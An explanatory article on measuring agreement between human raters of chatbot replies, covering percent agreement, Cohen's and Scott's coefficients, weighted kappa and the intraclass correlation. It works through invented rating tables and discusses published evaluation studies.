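# Measuring agreement between people who rate chatbots: Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

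## What does agreement between raters show about a chatbot evaluation?

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who rate the same things independently give them the same ratings. The usual measures come from psychology and from content analysis, the systematic labeling of texts. The best known are Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. According to Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, computational linguists adopted such measures in the mid-1990s, when they began to worry about how subjective their labels for dialogue and meaning were. Researchers who evaluate chatbots now have the same worry, since no instrument measures helpfulness, empathy or safety, and somebody has to read the chatbot's output and score it.

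*ESC-Skills* (2026) describes a typical evaluation of a library of written instructions that help language models give emotional support. Three people read replies to the same 100 test dialogues and scored each reply from 1 to 5 for empathy, helpfulness and overall quality. The researchers averaged the scores and compared each model with and without the instructions. With the instructions, average overall quality rose from 4.11 to 4.22 for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 3.47 to 3.91 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54.

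How much weight can a gain of 0.11 bear? That depends partly on whether three other people would have given similar scores, and the averages cannot settle it. A small invented example shows why. Raters A and B each score the same 100 replies for helpfulness, as 1 (unhelpful), 2 (partly helpful) or 3 (helpful):

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 1** | 15 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
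| **A gives 2** | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| **A gives 3** | 0 | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total for B** | 25 | 30 | 45 | 100 |

Each cell counts items, which are whatever the raters score. Here an item is a single reply, but in other studies it can be a whole conversation. The 10 at the left of the middle row means that A scored ten replies 2 and B scored the same replies 1. Both raters average exactly 2.20, but they scored 31 of the 100 replies differently.

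### What the numbers on a scale mean

Before counting disagreements it helps to know what kind of numbers the raters produced. The standard classification comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, who sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without changing what they express. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names. If raters mark faulty replies as 1 for a factual error, 2 for rudeness and 3 for missing the question, any reshuffling of the numbers would do as well. An ordinal scale adds an order, so any new numbers will serve as long as they rise in the same sequence. On an interval scale equal differences also mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. (Stevens had a fourth type, the ratio scale, which adds a true zero. The length of a reply in words is an example.)

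Helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Averaging the ratings treats these steps as equal. In the example above, if "helpful" is worth 5 instead of 3, the order stays the same, but the averages are no longer tied. A's becomes 3.00 and B's becomes 3.10, even though neither rater has changed their judgment of any reply.

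Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should average ordinal scores, but he conceded that doing so often gives fruitful results and that a ban would probably serve no good purpose. He advised caution. Some statisticians dislike his whole classification of scales. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who build it into statistical software ignore criticisms as old as the classification itself. Still, anyone who computes an agreement coefficient has to decide whether ratings of 1 and 3 disagree more than ratings of 2 and 3. On an ordinal scale they do, but categories such as rudeness and factual error have no order, so no two of them are further apart than any other two.

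### Which rater sees which item

In the simplest design, every rater scores every item, as in the invented table and in *ESC-Skills*. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design* (Gwet, 2018) calls this fully crossed. It requires the most ratings per item, but it makes a strict rater easier to identify because everyone has scored the same material.

Large studies often rotate raters instead. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), 500 people each rated between four and eight replies from a pool of 593, some written by humans and some by language models. At least four people rated each reply, but the raters differed from reply to reply, so a low score can mean either a poor reply or a harsh rater.

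An uneven split of strict and lenient raters can make equally good chatbots appear different. Suppose lenient raters give every reply from two chatbots a 4, and strict raters, who make up half the pool, give every reply a 3. If everyone rates everything, both chatbots average 3.5. But if strict raters happen to provide 60% of the first chatbot's ratings and 40% of the second's, the averages are 3.4 and 3.6. This spurious gap of 0.2 is nearly twice the gain for Qwen3.6-Plus above. The empathy researchers fitted a statistical model with a separate term for each rater's leniency, which is the right remedy, although the correction is rough when each person gives only a few scores.

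Gwet shows that rotating raters, so that each item gets its own randomly chosen pair, also makes the estimate of the agreement coefficient less precise than having all raters score every item. He objects to calling the result Cohen's kappa, since Cohen's derivation assumes that the same two people rate every item.

The third design takes the least work: raters overlap on part of the material and work alone on the rest. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes this as normal practice, but requires that the raters have written guidelines, work independently and come from a well-defined population, and that the shared sample represent the whole. Studies vary widely in how well they meet the last condition. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) drew ten conversations at random from each of 16 tasks and gave all its human raters the same 160. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026),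 a survey of how researchers use people to evaluate long generated texts, had five people classify 284 papers in separate batches and measured their agreement on five papers from the last round of training, which is too few to show much about agreement across the 284. One of the lead authors also re-checked 105 of the papers that others had classified, which is probably the better safeguard.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

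Agreement means that raters gave the same scores. Reliability means that the rating procedure distinguishes items consistently, whoever does the rating. Craggs and Wood, in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, say that when data are reliable, the categories do not depend on one person's idiosyncrasies and the raters share an understanding of what the categories mean. Validity is a separate question of whether the scores measure the quality they are supposed to measure.

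Ratings can be reliable even when the raters never agree. Suppose one rater gives four replies scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives the same replies 1, 2, 3 and 4. They disagree on every reply, but they rank the replies identically and their scores correlate perfectly. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that a correlation cannot detect a constant offset like this one. The offset does no harm if both raters score every chatbot and the researcher only wants to know which comes first, but it does a lot of harm if a team releases only replies that score 4 or more, or if the raters take turns scoring.

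Raters can give different scores and still rank chatbots the same way. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people rated three AI counselors and gave the same score 74.2% of the time. One was slightly more lenient, but both put the three systems in the same order. *TherapyGym* (2026), in which people scored therapy chatbots from 0 to 6, states that preserving rank order matters more than identical scores. It therefore reports correlations, and adds measures of agreement because correlations do not capture agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* uses only a correlation to compare human raters' 1-to-9 scores for flattery, which would not reveal whether one rater scored two points high throughout.

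Even perfect agreement between raters does not establish that their ratings are valid. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from Unofficial Google Data Science, gives the example of using a bathroom scale to measure height. The scale's readings are consistent and even correlate with height, but they measure weight.

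The obvious bias for chatbot raters to share is a preference for longer replies. Two raters who both simply reward the longer reply will agree closely, but their ratings will measure word count. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue systems, puts the bias toward longer replies at 12.9% for human raters and 17.3% for AI judges, the language models that score output in place of people. It is hard to say how much of such a preference is a mistake, because longer replies are often better. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so a rater who looked only at length would have been right almost every time. The researchers then regenerated the weaker outputs to make them longer than the better ones, and had 12 of the original raters judge the pairs again. They caution that even this does not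 isolate a length bias, since rewriting an output to a new length may also change its quality. An agreement coefficient cannot establish that ratings are valid, because that takes evidence from outside the ratings.

### Percent agreement and the role of chance

The most direct measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which raters gave the same score. A and B match on 15 + 20 + 34 = 69 of their 100 replies, so their agreement is 0.69. With three or more raters, percent agreement is the share of pairs of ratings that match. If three people give a reply 4, 4 and 5, one of the three pairs matches.

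Whether 0.69 is good depends on how often the raters would agree by chance. Suppose we shuffled B's 100 scores and assigned them to the replies at random. B gave a 1 to a quarter of the replies, so about 5 of the 20 replies that A scored 1 would also get a 1 from B. In the same way, about 12 of A's 40 twos and 18 of A's 40 threes would match. Chance alone would therefore produce 35 matches on average, compared with the 69 observed.

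The baseline for chance agreement also varies between studies. Artstein and Poesio note that people who choose at random and evenly between two categories agree half the time, and among three categories a third of the time, so a scale with fewer categories can show higher agreement even if the raters are no more reliable. The baseline rises further when raters use some categories much more than others. Unofficial Google Data Science gives the example of two people who answer a yes-or-no question by each rolling a die and saying yes only on a six. They agree 72% of the time. The same effect must account for some of the 74.2% agreement in *PsychAgent*, where roughly four-fifths of all ratings were a 4 or a 5.

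Some papers count scores within one point of each other as agreement. On a short scale this is close to meaningless, since A and B are within one point on 99 replies out of 100, and the shuffled scores would be within one point on 81. It can also hide real differences. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot advice, had two people rate each of 4,134 replies on up to three dimensions. They agreed exactly 87.9% of the time on two dimensions and 81.1% on the third. Within one point, the figures were 99.1%, 97.4% and 98.2%, so the third dimension moved from last place to second.

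Craggs and Wood conclude that percent agreement gives no information about reliability and that reporting it is potentially misleading. James calls it a useful baseline to report alongside a coefficient that corrects for chance. James's advice is better, if only because readers can use the two numbers to calculate how much agreement the researchers expected by chance, which papers seldom state.

The correction itself has one form in all the coefficients named so far:

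coefficient = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

A and B disagree on 0.31 of the replies, and would disagree on 0.65 if their scores were paired at random. The ratio is 0.48, so the coefficient, which in this version is Cohen's kappa, is 1 minus 0.48, or 0.52. The two raters disagree about half as often as they would if their scores were unrelated. A coefficient of 1 means that they never disagree, 0 means that they disagree as often as random pairing predicts, and a negative value means that they disagree more often than that. Many papers write the formula with agreement instead, as observed minus expected agreement, divided by 1 minus expected agreement. The two versions are equivalent whenever disagreement is 1 minus agreement.

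The coefficients differ in what they count as disagreement. The observed disagreement of 0.31 counts every mismatch equally, although 30 of the 31 are off by a single point. A coefficient can instead give more weight to the one reply that A scored 1 and B scored 3, with the weight depending on the type of scale. The coefficients also differ in how they calculate expected agreement. Pairing A's distribution of scores with B's gives 0.350, pooling all 200 scores and pairing at random from the pool gives 0.354, and assuming that all three categories are equally likely gives 0.333. The choice makes little difference here, but it can matter more when raters use the categories very differently. None of these methods assumes that people actually rate at random. Artstein says the pooled version only serves to calculate how much agreement arbitrary ratings would produce.

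The expected disagreement grows with the variety of the items, because it is calculated by pairing scores across different items. Artstein describes a study in which four people rated the coherence of a question-answering character's replies from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 for all replies together and 0.794 for the replies that tried to answer the question. For the evasive replies, which the character gave when the software had little confidence that it had understood, alpha was 0.097, barely above chance, even though these made up about half of the data. The raters could reliably tell an answer from an evasion, which kept the overall alpha high. But they did not reliably agree on which evasions were better, so their ratings would have been no use for comparing two chatbots on their evasive replies.

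## What does Cohen's kappa measure?

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two raters and nominal categories. Calculating it requires only the percent agreement and each rater's marginal distribution, meaning how often that rater used each category.

In the running example, the 35 chance matches come from multiplying A's share by B's share for each score and adding up the products:

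chance agreement = (0.20 × 0.25) + (0.40 × 0.30) + (0.40 × 0.45) = 0.35

With the observed agreement of 0.69, that gives

kappa = (0.69 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 0.34 ÷ 0.65 = 0.52

The 0.65 is the distance between chance agreement and perfect agreement, and A and B covered 52% of it.

### How high and how low kappa can go

A kappa above 0 means only that two raters agreed more often than expected by chance. Cohen himself, quoted by Artstein and Poesio, considered this a trivial finding.

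Kappa can fall slightly below zero by chance when ratings are unrelated, but a large negative value suggests that somebody read the labels the wrong way round. The lower limit is −1, which kappa reaches only if two raters each pass half of the replies and disagree on every one. With A's and B's marginal distributions, the lowest possible value is −0.35 ÷ 0.65, or −0.54.

Kappa's maximum also depends on how often each rater uses each category. If two raters use the categories at different rates, they cannot agree on every item, so kappa cannot reach 1. A gave twenty 1s and B gave 25, so they can agree on at most 20 1s. They can agree on at most 30 2s and 40 3s. That makes at most 90 matches and a maximum kappa of (0.90 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65, or 0.85.

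In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that trigger readers' cognitive biases, two people read 50 articles and marked which types of trigger each one contained. One found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in only 11, and kappa was 0.47. This is the highest value those totals allow, so the stricter rater's 11 articles must all have been among the other's 24. The raters disagreed about how much negativity an article needs before it counts, which is also how the paper explains the disagreement. A team that saw only the kappa might rewrite the category's definition when its raters only needed a common cut-off.

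The two people still labeled 13 of the 50 articles differently, so it would be a mistake to divide kappa by its maximum and call their ratings perfect. Anyone who hired only one of them would get a very different count depending on which one they chose.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Cohen's formula breaks down if raters rotate, because "A's marginal distribution" is then a blend of several people's habits and describes none of them.

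The raters also have to work separately. Artstein and Poesio list common practices that break this rule, such as discussing judgments, settling them by majority vote, or consulting each other when the instructions do not cover a case. They are also wary of using experts who have worked together for years, since these experts may agree because they know the research and not because the instructions are clear. The same worry applies when researchers rate chatbot output for their own paper.

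Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that the items should be independent of one another. Ten replies from one conversation do not really meet this condition, since a rater who has lost patience with the chatbot by the third reply may rate the rest lower.

Cohen's kappa requires each rater to put every item into exactly one category. This is awkward for error types, because a reply can be both rude and factually wrong. If raters must choose a single label, two people who noticed the same faults may still choose different ones. *BAIT* avoids this problem by using a separate yes-or-no judgment for each error type and calculating a separate kappa for each.

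Finally, Cohen's kappa counts all mismatches equally. Artstein and Poesio consider this a serious limitation even for categories without an order. In labeling dialogue, for instance, confusing acceptance of a proposal with rejection is worse than confusing two kinds of question.

### Does kappa correct for guessing?

People often describe kappa as a correction for random guessing. James does so, and Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, describe chance agreement as the result of raters rating at random. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes Cohen's baseline more exactly, as an "always guess" model in which both raters guess on every item while keeping their own category totals.

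Hardly anyone believes that raters behave like this, and the formula doesn't test whether they do. Suppose B had given every reply the same score as A, and neither had guessed. Chance agreement would still be 0.20² + 0.40² + 0.40² = 0.36. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) makes the general point that the baseline comes from a model of how people would assign labels if the agreement of interest were absent, rather than from observation.

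Kappa can be 0.52 whether or not the raters guessed, so nobody can work out from it how much they guessed. Suppose A and B both knew the right score for 52 replies and guessed on the other 48, using each score at their usual rates. They would match on all 52 and, by luck, on about 17 of the 48, for a total of 69, the same as in the table. But the guesses would also leave about nine replies with a 1 from one rater and a 3 from the other, and the table has only one. Almost all the real mismatches are between neighboring scores, which looks much more like two people who see roughly the same quality but set the boundaries between scores in different places.

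### Scott's pi and biased raters

William Scott published a different model of the baseline in 1955, five years before Cohen. According to Artstein and Poesio, Scott assumed that random labels would follow the actual distribution of the categories, which is best estimated from the two raters' combined ratings. His coefficient, pi, therefore uses the pooled baseline, which is 0.354 in the running example (the sum of the squares of the pooled shares, 22.5%, 35% and 42.5%). Pi comes to 0.520, against 0.523 for kappa.

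Pi is never higher than kappa, and the two are equal only when both raters use the categories at the same rates. The gap depends on rater bias, which here means the difference between the raters' marginal distributions. With two raters, pooling these distributions raises chance agreement by the square of half the difference in each category, summed over the categories. A and B differ by 5, 10 and 5 percentage points, so the increase is 0.025² + 0.05² + 0.025², or less than 0.004. Because the differences are squared, modest ones have almost no effect on chance agreement, but large ones can raise it noticeably.

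*The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) illustrates the problem with two invented pairs of raters. The raters in each pair read 100 occurrences of "Okay" in dialogues and decide whether the speaker is accepting a proposal or only acknowledging it.

| | Similar raters | Biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose acceptance | 40 | 40 |
| Both choose acknowledgment | 25 | 25 |
| Only the first rater chooses acceptance | 15 | 35 |
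| Only the second rater chooses acceptance | 20 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Scott's pi | 0.28 | 0.28 |

(The paper reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.418, but its counts give the values above.) Both pairs agree on 65 items. The biased raters differ much more in how they use the labels, with one accepting 75 items and the other 40, yet their kappa is higher. Raters with opposite leanings would match less often by chance, so chance agreement falls from 0.51 to 0.45 and the same 65 matches give a higher kappa.

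Di Eugenio and Glass call this a paradox, but they still prefer Cohen's baseline for research on dialogue. In such studies the same two to four people usually label the same material, and they favor different labels. Pooling hides who favors which labels, and researchers need to know that to improve the instructions. Di Eugenio and Glass would use the pooled baseline mainly when different people label different items, but they recommend reporting the pooled coefficient alongside kappa to guard against bias.

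Craggs and Wood draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that an agreement study should predict how the labeling scheme will work with other raters, so the raters should be interchangeable. Adjusting for the leanings of two particular people reveals little about the next two, and anyone can see those leanings in the table of ratings without calculating kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff go further and reject kappa for judging the reliability of data, because kappa, like a correlation, is 0 when the two raters' labels are statistically unrelated to each other. They want a coefficient that is 0 when the labels are unrelated to the items.

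Artstein and Poesio think part of this quarrel rests on a misunderstanding. Some critics of pi wrongly assume that it requires raters to have similar habits. Kappa doesn't really encourage raters to diverge either, because percent agreement changes when their habits do. If the first of the biased raters adopted the second one's stricter standard for acceptance, all 35 mismatches could disappear, which would raise kappa to 1.

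They think the choice between pi and kappa depends on whose agreement is being measured. Pi uses the chance agreement expected of arbitrary raters, while kappa uses that expected of the two people who did the rating. They compare these two people to stock analysts, an optimist who usually recommends buying and a pessimist who usually recommends selling. The analysts will often disagree, so their advice is not very reproducible, and pi is the right measure of reproducibility. But when both recommend buying, an investor has more reason to listen than if the advice came from two optimists, and kappa partly reflects this.

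Both situations can occur with chatbots. If two people score a shared sample of replies and then divide up the rest, the lenient one will distort the results, and pi is the better guide. If a lenient and a strict reviewer both read every reply and the team releases only what both of them pass, kappa is a reasonable choice. Craggs and Wood seem right about most published evaluations, since readers usually want to know whether other raters would have reached the same result. Still, the choice matters less than their argument suggests. For negativity bias in *BAIT*, where one person marked 24 articles and the other 11, kappa is 0.47 and pi would be 0.43. Readers would learn more from those two totals than from a switch to pi.

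### Where unweighted kappa fits

This form of kappa suits questions whose answers have no order or only two possible values, such as which type of error a reply contains, whether the chatbot refused a request, or whether a reply passes or fails.

With three or more categories, a single kappa can hide differences in agreement between categories, and Warrens (2014) considers separate coefficients for each category more informative. Each coefficient treats one category as a yes-or-no question. In the running example, kappa is 0.57 for "is this reply a 1?", 0.35 for "is it a 2?" and 0.65 for "is it a 3?". The overall kappa of 0.52 is a weighted average of these, and agreement is weakest for the middle category. If the three categories had been error types, the team could use these figures to identify which definition to rewrite.

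The 0.65 is also the kappa when the ratings are reduced to pass or fail and only a 3 passes. A team that only wants to know which replies are fit for release could reasonably report that figure, provided it chose the pass mark before seeing the ratings.

Unweighted kappa is a poor fit for scores from 1 to 5 because it ignores their order. If the labels 2 and 3 were swapped for both raters in the running example, A and B would be two points apart on 14 replies instead of one, but kappa would still be 0.52. Adding points to the scale tends to make matters worse, because careful raters then have more chances to disagree about where one score ends and the next begins.

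Hayes and Krippendorff describe a case in which ignoring the order of the ratings greatly lowered the measured agreement. Five people read newspaper articles about an election and rated how the challenger came across, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. When they disagreed, their ratings were usually one step apart. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 when the ratings were treated as unordered categories and 0.76 when they were treated as ordered.

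## When should a near miss count for less? Weighted kappa and ordered ratings

Eight years after the original kappa, Cohen (1968) published a new version in *Weighted kappa*. The researcher gives each possible mismatch a weight that expresses how serious it is, so a near miss can count for less than a large mismatch.

### From weights to a coefficient

The formula has the same form as before:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ expected weighted disagreement)

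Each cell of the table contributes its share of replies multiplied by the weight of that mismatch, and the observed disagreement is the sum of these products. The expected disagreement uses the same weights, but with the shares that chance would produce given each rater's marginal distribution. Exact matches have a weight of 0. If every mismatch has a weight of 1, the result is ordinary kappa.

Cohen left the weights to the researcher. In practice most people use one of two ready-made sets, which date from the early 1970s. If one rater gives a reply the score i and the other gives it j, the weights are

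linear weight = |i − j|

quadratic weight = (i − j)²

A two-point difference therefore counts twice as much as a one-point difference under linear weights, and four times as much under quadratic weights. For raters A and B in the running example, the calculation needs only four shares:

| | Observed share | Share expected by chance | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point apart | 0.30 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
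| Two points apart | 0.01 | 0.19 | 2 | 4 |

With linear weights, the observed disagreement is 0.30 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.32 and the expected disagreement is 0.46 + 2 × 0.19 = 0.84, so kappa is 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.84, or 0.62. With quadratic weights, the observed and expected disagreements are 0.34 and 1.22, so kappa is 0.72. Unweighted kappa for the same 100 pairs of scores was 0.52.

Many papers and programs use credit for agreement instead of penalties for disagreement. An exact match earns a credit of 1, the largest possible mismatch earns 0, and anything in between earns part of the credit. Van Oest (2023), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, lists the credits for a five-point scale:

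| Points apart | Linear credit | Quadratic credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

A credit of 0.94 for a near miss is high, but weighted kappa gives the same credit to near misses expected by chance. On the three-point scale that A and B used, quadratic weights give a one-point difference a credit of 0.75. This raises their observed agreement from 0.69 to 0.915, but it also raises the agreement expected by chance from 0.35 to 0.695.

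Weighting raises kappa only if large mismatches are rarer, relative to chance, than small ones. A and B are one point apart about 65% as often as chance predicts, and two points apart only 5% as often. With labels 2 and 3 swapped, as in the previous section, linear kappa is 0.44 and quadratic kappa is 0.35, both below the unweighted 0.52.

Real ratings usually look like the first case. Van Oest cites Warrens's comparison of 20 published tables, in which quadratic weights gave a higher kappa than linear weights 19 times. An exception is in Cohen's 1968 paper, where two psychiatrists sorted patients into three diagnoses of increasing severity and were two steps apart on 10% of them. In *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients*, Vanbelle calculates kappas of 0.49 unweighted, 0.47 with linear weights and 0.45 with quadratic weights for these ratings.

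### What the two sets of weights measure

Linear kappa compares the average distance between two raters' scores with the average distance expected by chance. A and B are 0.32 points apart on average, compared with 0.84 expected by chance. Quadratic kappa uses squared distances, so it depends much more on the few replies where the raters are far apart.

Vanbelle shows how much this can matter by inventing a second pair of psychiatrists with the same marginal distributions as Cohen's. The real pair matched on 70% of patients and the invented pair on only 61%, but the invented pair were two steps apart on only 1%. Both pairs have an average distance of 0.40, and so the same linear kappa of 0.47. Quadratic kappa is 0.45 for the real pair and 0.62 for the invented one. Vanbelle recommends reporting both coefficients, since comparing them distinguishes frequent small disagreements from rare large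 ones.

Linear kappa has another interpretation that is useful to teams with a pass mark. Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, explains that it is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas at every possible cut-off on the scale. A three-point scale has two cut-offs. A and B have a kappa of 0.57 when only a 1 fails and 0.65 when only a 3 passes. Weighting these by the disagreement expected at each cut-off (0.35 and 0.49) gives their linear kappa of 0.62. Linear weights count a two-point mismatch twice as much as a one-point mismatch because it crosses both cut-offs instead of one.

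### Two raters who never match

Suppose two raters score 100 replies on a four-point scale, and each uses every score 25 times. Whenever one rater gives a 1, the other gives a 2, and whenever one gives a 3, the other gives a 4, so their scores for a reply always differ by one point.

| | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed disagreement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
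| Kappa | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Depending on the weights, these raters are worse than chance, slightly better than chance, or fairly reliable. All three results are correct, because the raters do agree on which 50 replies belong in the lower half of the scale and which 50 belong in the upper half. If a 3 is enough to pass, their kappa is 1. If only a 4 passes, it is −0.33, and the second rater would release none of the 25 replies that the first would release. The linear kappa of 0.20 averages over these cut-offs, so it doesn't describe the agreement at either one.

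If the raters swap neighboring scores in the same way on a ten-point scale, they still never match, but their quadratic kappa rises to 0.94. This value is also correct, since a difference of one point is small compared with the range of scores they used. But describing 0.94 as nearly perfect agreement would be very misleading, and comparing it with a coefficient from a four-point scale would be unwise. Warrens notes earlier work that also found that quadratic kappa tends to rise with the number of categories.

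Warrens's own objection is that exact matches can have no effect on quadratic kappa. He constructs three tables for a three-point scale, each with the same 16 mismatches and the same 13 matches on the two outer scores. The tables differ only in how many replies both raters place in the middle category.

| Replies both raters place in the middle | Percent agreement | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
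|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 71 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

This happens on any scale with an odd number of categories if one rater uses it symmetrically (here, with as many 1s as 3s). The extra matches then reduce the observed and expected squared distances by the same proportion. Warrens considers this a failure and recommends linear weights to anyone reporting a single coefficient for ordered ratings.

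He is right if the question is how often raters agree. But quadratic kappa may still work as a measure of reliability, in the sense of how well the ratings distinguish items. Seventy-one replies that both raters call average add no evidence that the raters can tell a good reply from a bad one. The exact result will seldom apply to chatbot ratings anyway, because they tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

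### Quadratic weights and the intraclass correlation

The main argument for quadratic weights is their connection to the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in numerical ratings that comes from real differences between items. Fleiss and Cohen pointed out the connection in 1973. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give a formula that makes it easy to see:

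quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance ÷ [variance of A + variance of B + n/(n − 1) × (mean of A − mean of B)²]

Here n is the number of items, and the covariance measures how far the two raters' scores rise and fall together. The last term in the denominator penalizes a difference in leniency. Without it, the formula is that of an ICC that ignores such differences. The ICC that counts them is almost identical to quadratic kappa unless there are very few items. (Which type of ICC a study should use depends on how it assigns raters, a question that belongs with the number of raters.)

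A and B both average 2.20, so the last term is zero. Their variances are 0.56 and 0.66 and their covariance is 0.44, so quadratic kappa and the ICC both equal 0.88 ÷ 1.22, or 0.72. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also 0.72.

The coefficients differ when one rater is stricter. In the first section, two raters scored the same four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their correlation is 1, and so is the ICC that ignores leniency, but their quadratic kappa is 0.71. De Raadt and colleagues show that when raters' scores are positively related, quadratic kappa is never higher than that ICC, and that ICC is never higher than the Pearson correlation.

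De Raadt and colleagues then tested how much the choice matters in practice by simulating pairs of raters who scored 200 items on a five-point scale. They drew 10,000 datasets for each of eight combinations of agreement, leniency and spread. When agreement was high, quadratic kappa was usually within 0.10 of the Pearson correlation, but linear and quadratic kappa were never that close to each other. So the choice between linear and quadratic weights matters more than the choice between quadratic kappa and a correlation.

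They conclude that researchers should use unweighted kappa if only exact agreement matters and the Pearson correlation otherwise, because critics have long attacked the weights in weighted kappa as arbitrary, while hardly anybody objects to a correlation. This seems like poor advice for chatbot ratings, and one of their own datasets shows why. Seven pathologists, making 21 pairs of raters, classified 118 tissue samples on a five-step scale from healthy to invasive cancer. For 15 pairs, the Pearson correlation and quadratic kappa were within 0.10 of each other. The other six were the pairs whose average ratings differed most, by at least 0.59 of a step. In the most extreme pair, one pathologist averaged 2.65 and the other 1.76, and their correlation was 0.57 but their quadratic kappa only 0.40. The correlation was therefore a good substitute except when one rater was much harsher than the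 other, which an agreement study ought to detect.

### A chatbot study that reports both

Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, asked five chatbots 15 questions. Two of the investigators independently scored the 75 replies for accuracy (0 to 2) and completeness (1 to 3), without knowing which chatbot had written them. Quadratic kappa was 0.876 for accuracy and 0.908 for completeness. The overall ICC, of the type that counts differences in leniency as disagreement, was 0.85.

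On 75 replies, this ICC and quadratic kappa would differ only in the third decimal place if they were computed from the same scores, so the ICC can't count as independent support for the two kappas.

The printed figures also conflict. For the 15 replies about social and behavioral science, both kappas are 1.000, so the investigators must have agreed on every accuracy and completeness score. Any ICC based on those scores would also be 1, but the paper gives 0.83. Seven of the ten kappas for individual subject areas also lie outside the confidence intervals printed next to them. For example, the accuracy kappa of 1.000 for social and behavioral science has an interval from 0.76 to 0.93. The paper describes the kappas as a re-analysis, so the most likely explanation is that the researchers recalculated them and left the older intervals and ICCs in place.

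The weights probably made little difference to the accuracy kappa. Every final accuracy score was a 1 or a 2, and with only two categories the unweighted, linear and quadratic kappas are identical. The weights could have mattered only where one investigator initially gave a reply a 0.

The investigators may still have agreed closely, and the kappas may well be right. According to the paper, the scores are openly available, so anyone can check. When a table reports both quadratic kappa and an ICC, the ICC can be far higher simply because it ignores leniency and one rater is stricter. But if the ICC counts leniency and describes a single rater's scores, a large gap when more than a few items were rated means that the two were calculated from different scores or that one of them is wrong.

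### Choosing the weights

Weighting makes sense when the distance between two scores is meaningful, as on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5. A list of error types normally has no such distances, although Cohen's method lets a researcher count some confusions between unordered categories as worse than others.

Weighted kappa needs more than an order, however. Linear weights treat every step on the scale as equally large, and quadratic weights also count one two-point mismatch as much as four one-point mismatches. Stevens's doubts about averaging ordinal scores apply here too. In the running example, the spacing has little effect. If "helpful" is worth 5 instead of 3, linear kappa rises from 0.62 to 0.64 and quadratic kappa falls from 0.72 to 0.71. Switching from linear to quadratic weights has a larger effect, raising kappa by 0.10 at the original spacing.

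Van Oest suggests linear weights by default, quadratic weights when only large disagreements are a problem, and weights based on the square root of the distance when even small disagreements are serious. Square-root weights give a one-point difference on a five-point scale a credit of only 0.50. For chatbot evaluations, the choice can also depend on how the scores will be used. If researchers are going to average the scores and compare the averages, quadratic kappa is a natural choice, because averages and variances already treat the scores as evenly spaced numbers. If a team may set a pass mark later, linear kappa summarizes agreement across all the possible marks.

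Unweighted kappa is sometimes the right coefficient even for an ordered scale. Suppose a 1 means that the team blocks a reply, a 2 that a person reviews it, and a 3 that it goes out unchanged. If each wrong decision is about equally bad, a one-point disagreement should count as much as a two-point disagreement.

Custom weights are useful when one boundary matters more than the others. If the scores in the running example were safety ratings, with 1 for harmful, 2 for safe but clumsy and 3 for safe and well put, a team might decide that crossing the boundary between harmful and safe is three times as bad as crossing the other one. A mismatch between 1 and 2 would then have a weight of 3, one between 2 and 3 a weight of 1, and one between 1 and 3 a weight of 4, because it crosses both boundaries. With these weights, the observed disagreement is 0.62, the expected disagreement is 1.54, and kappa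 is 0.60.

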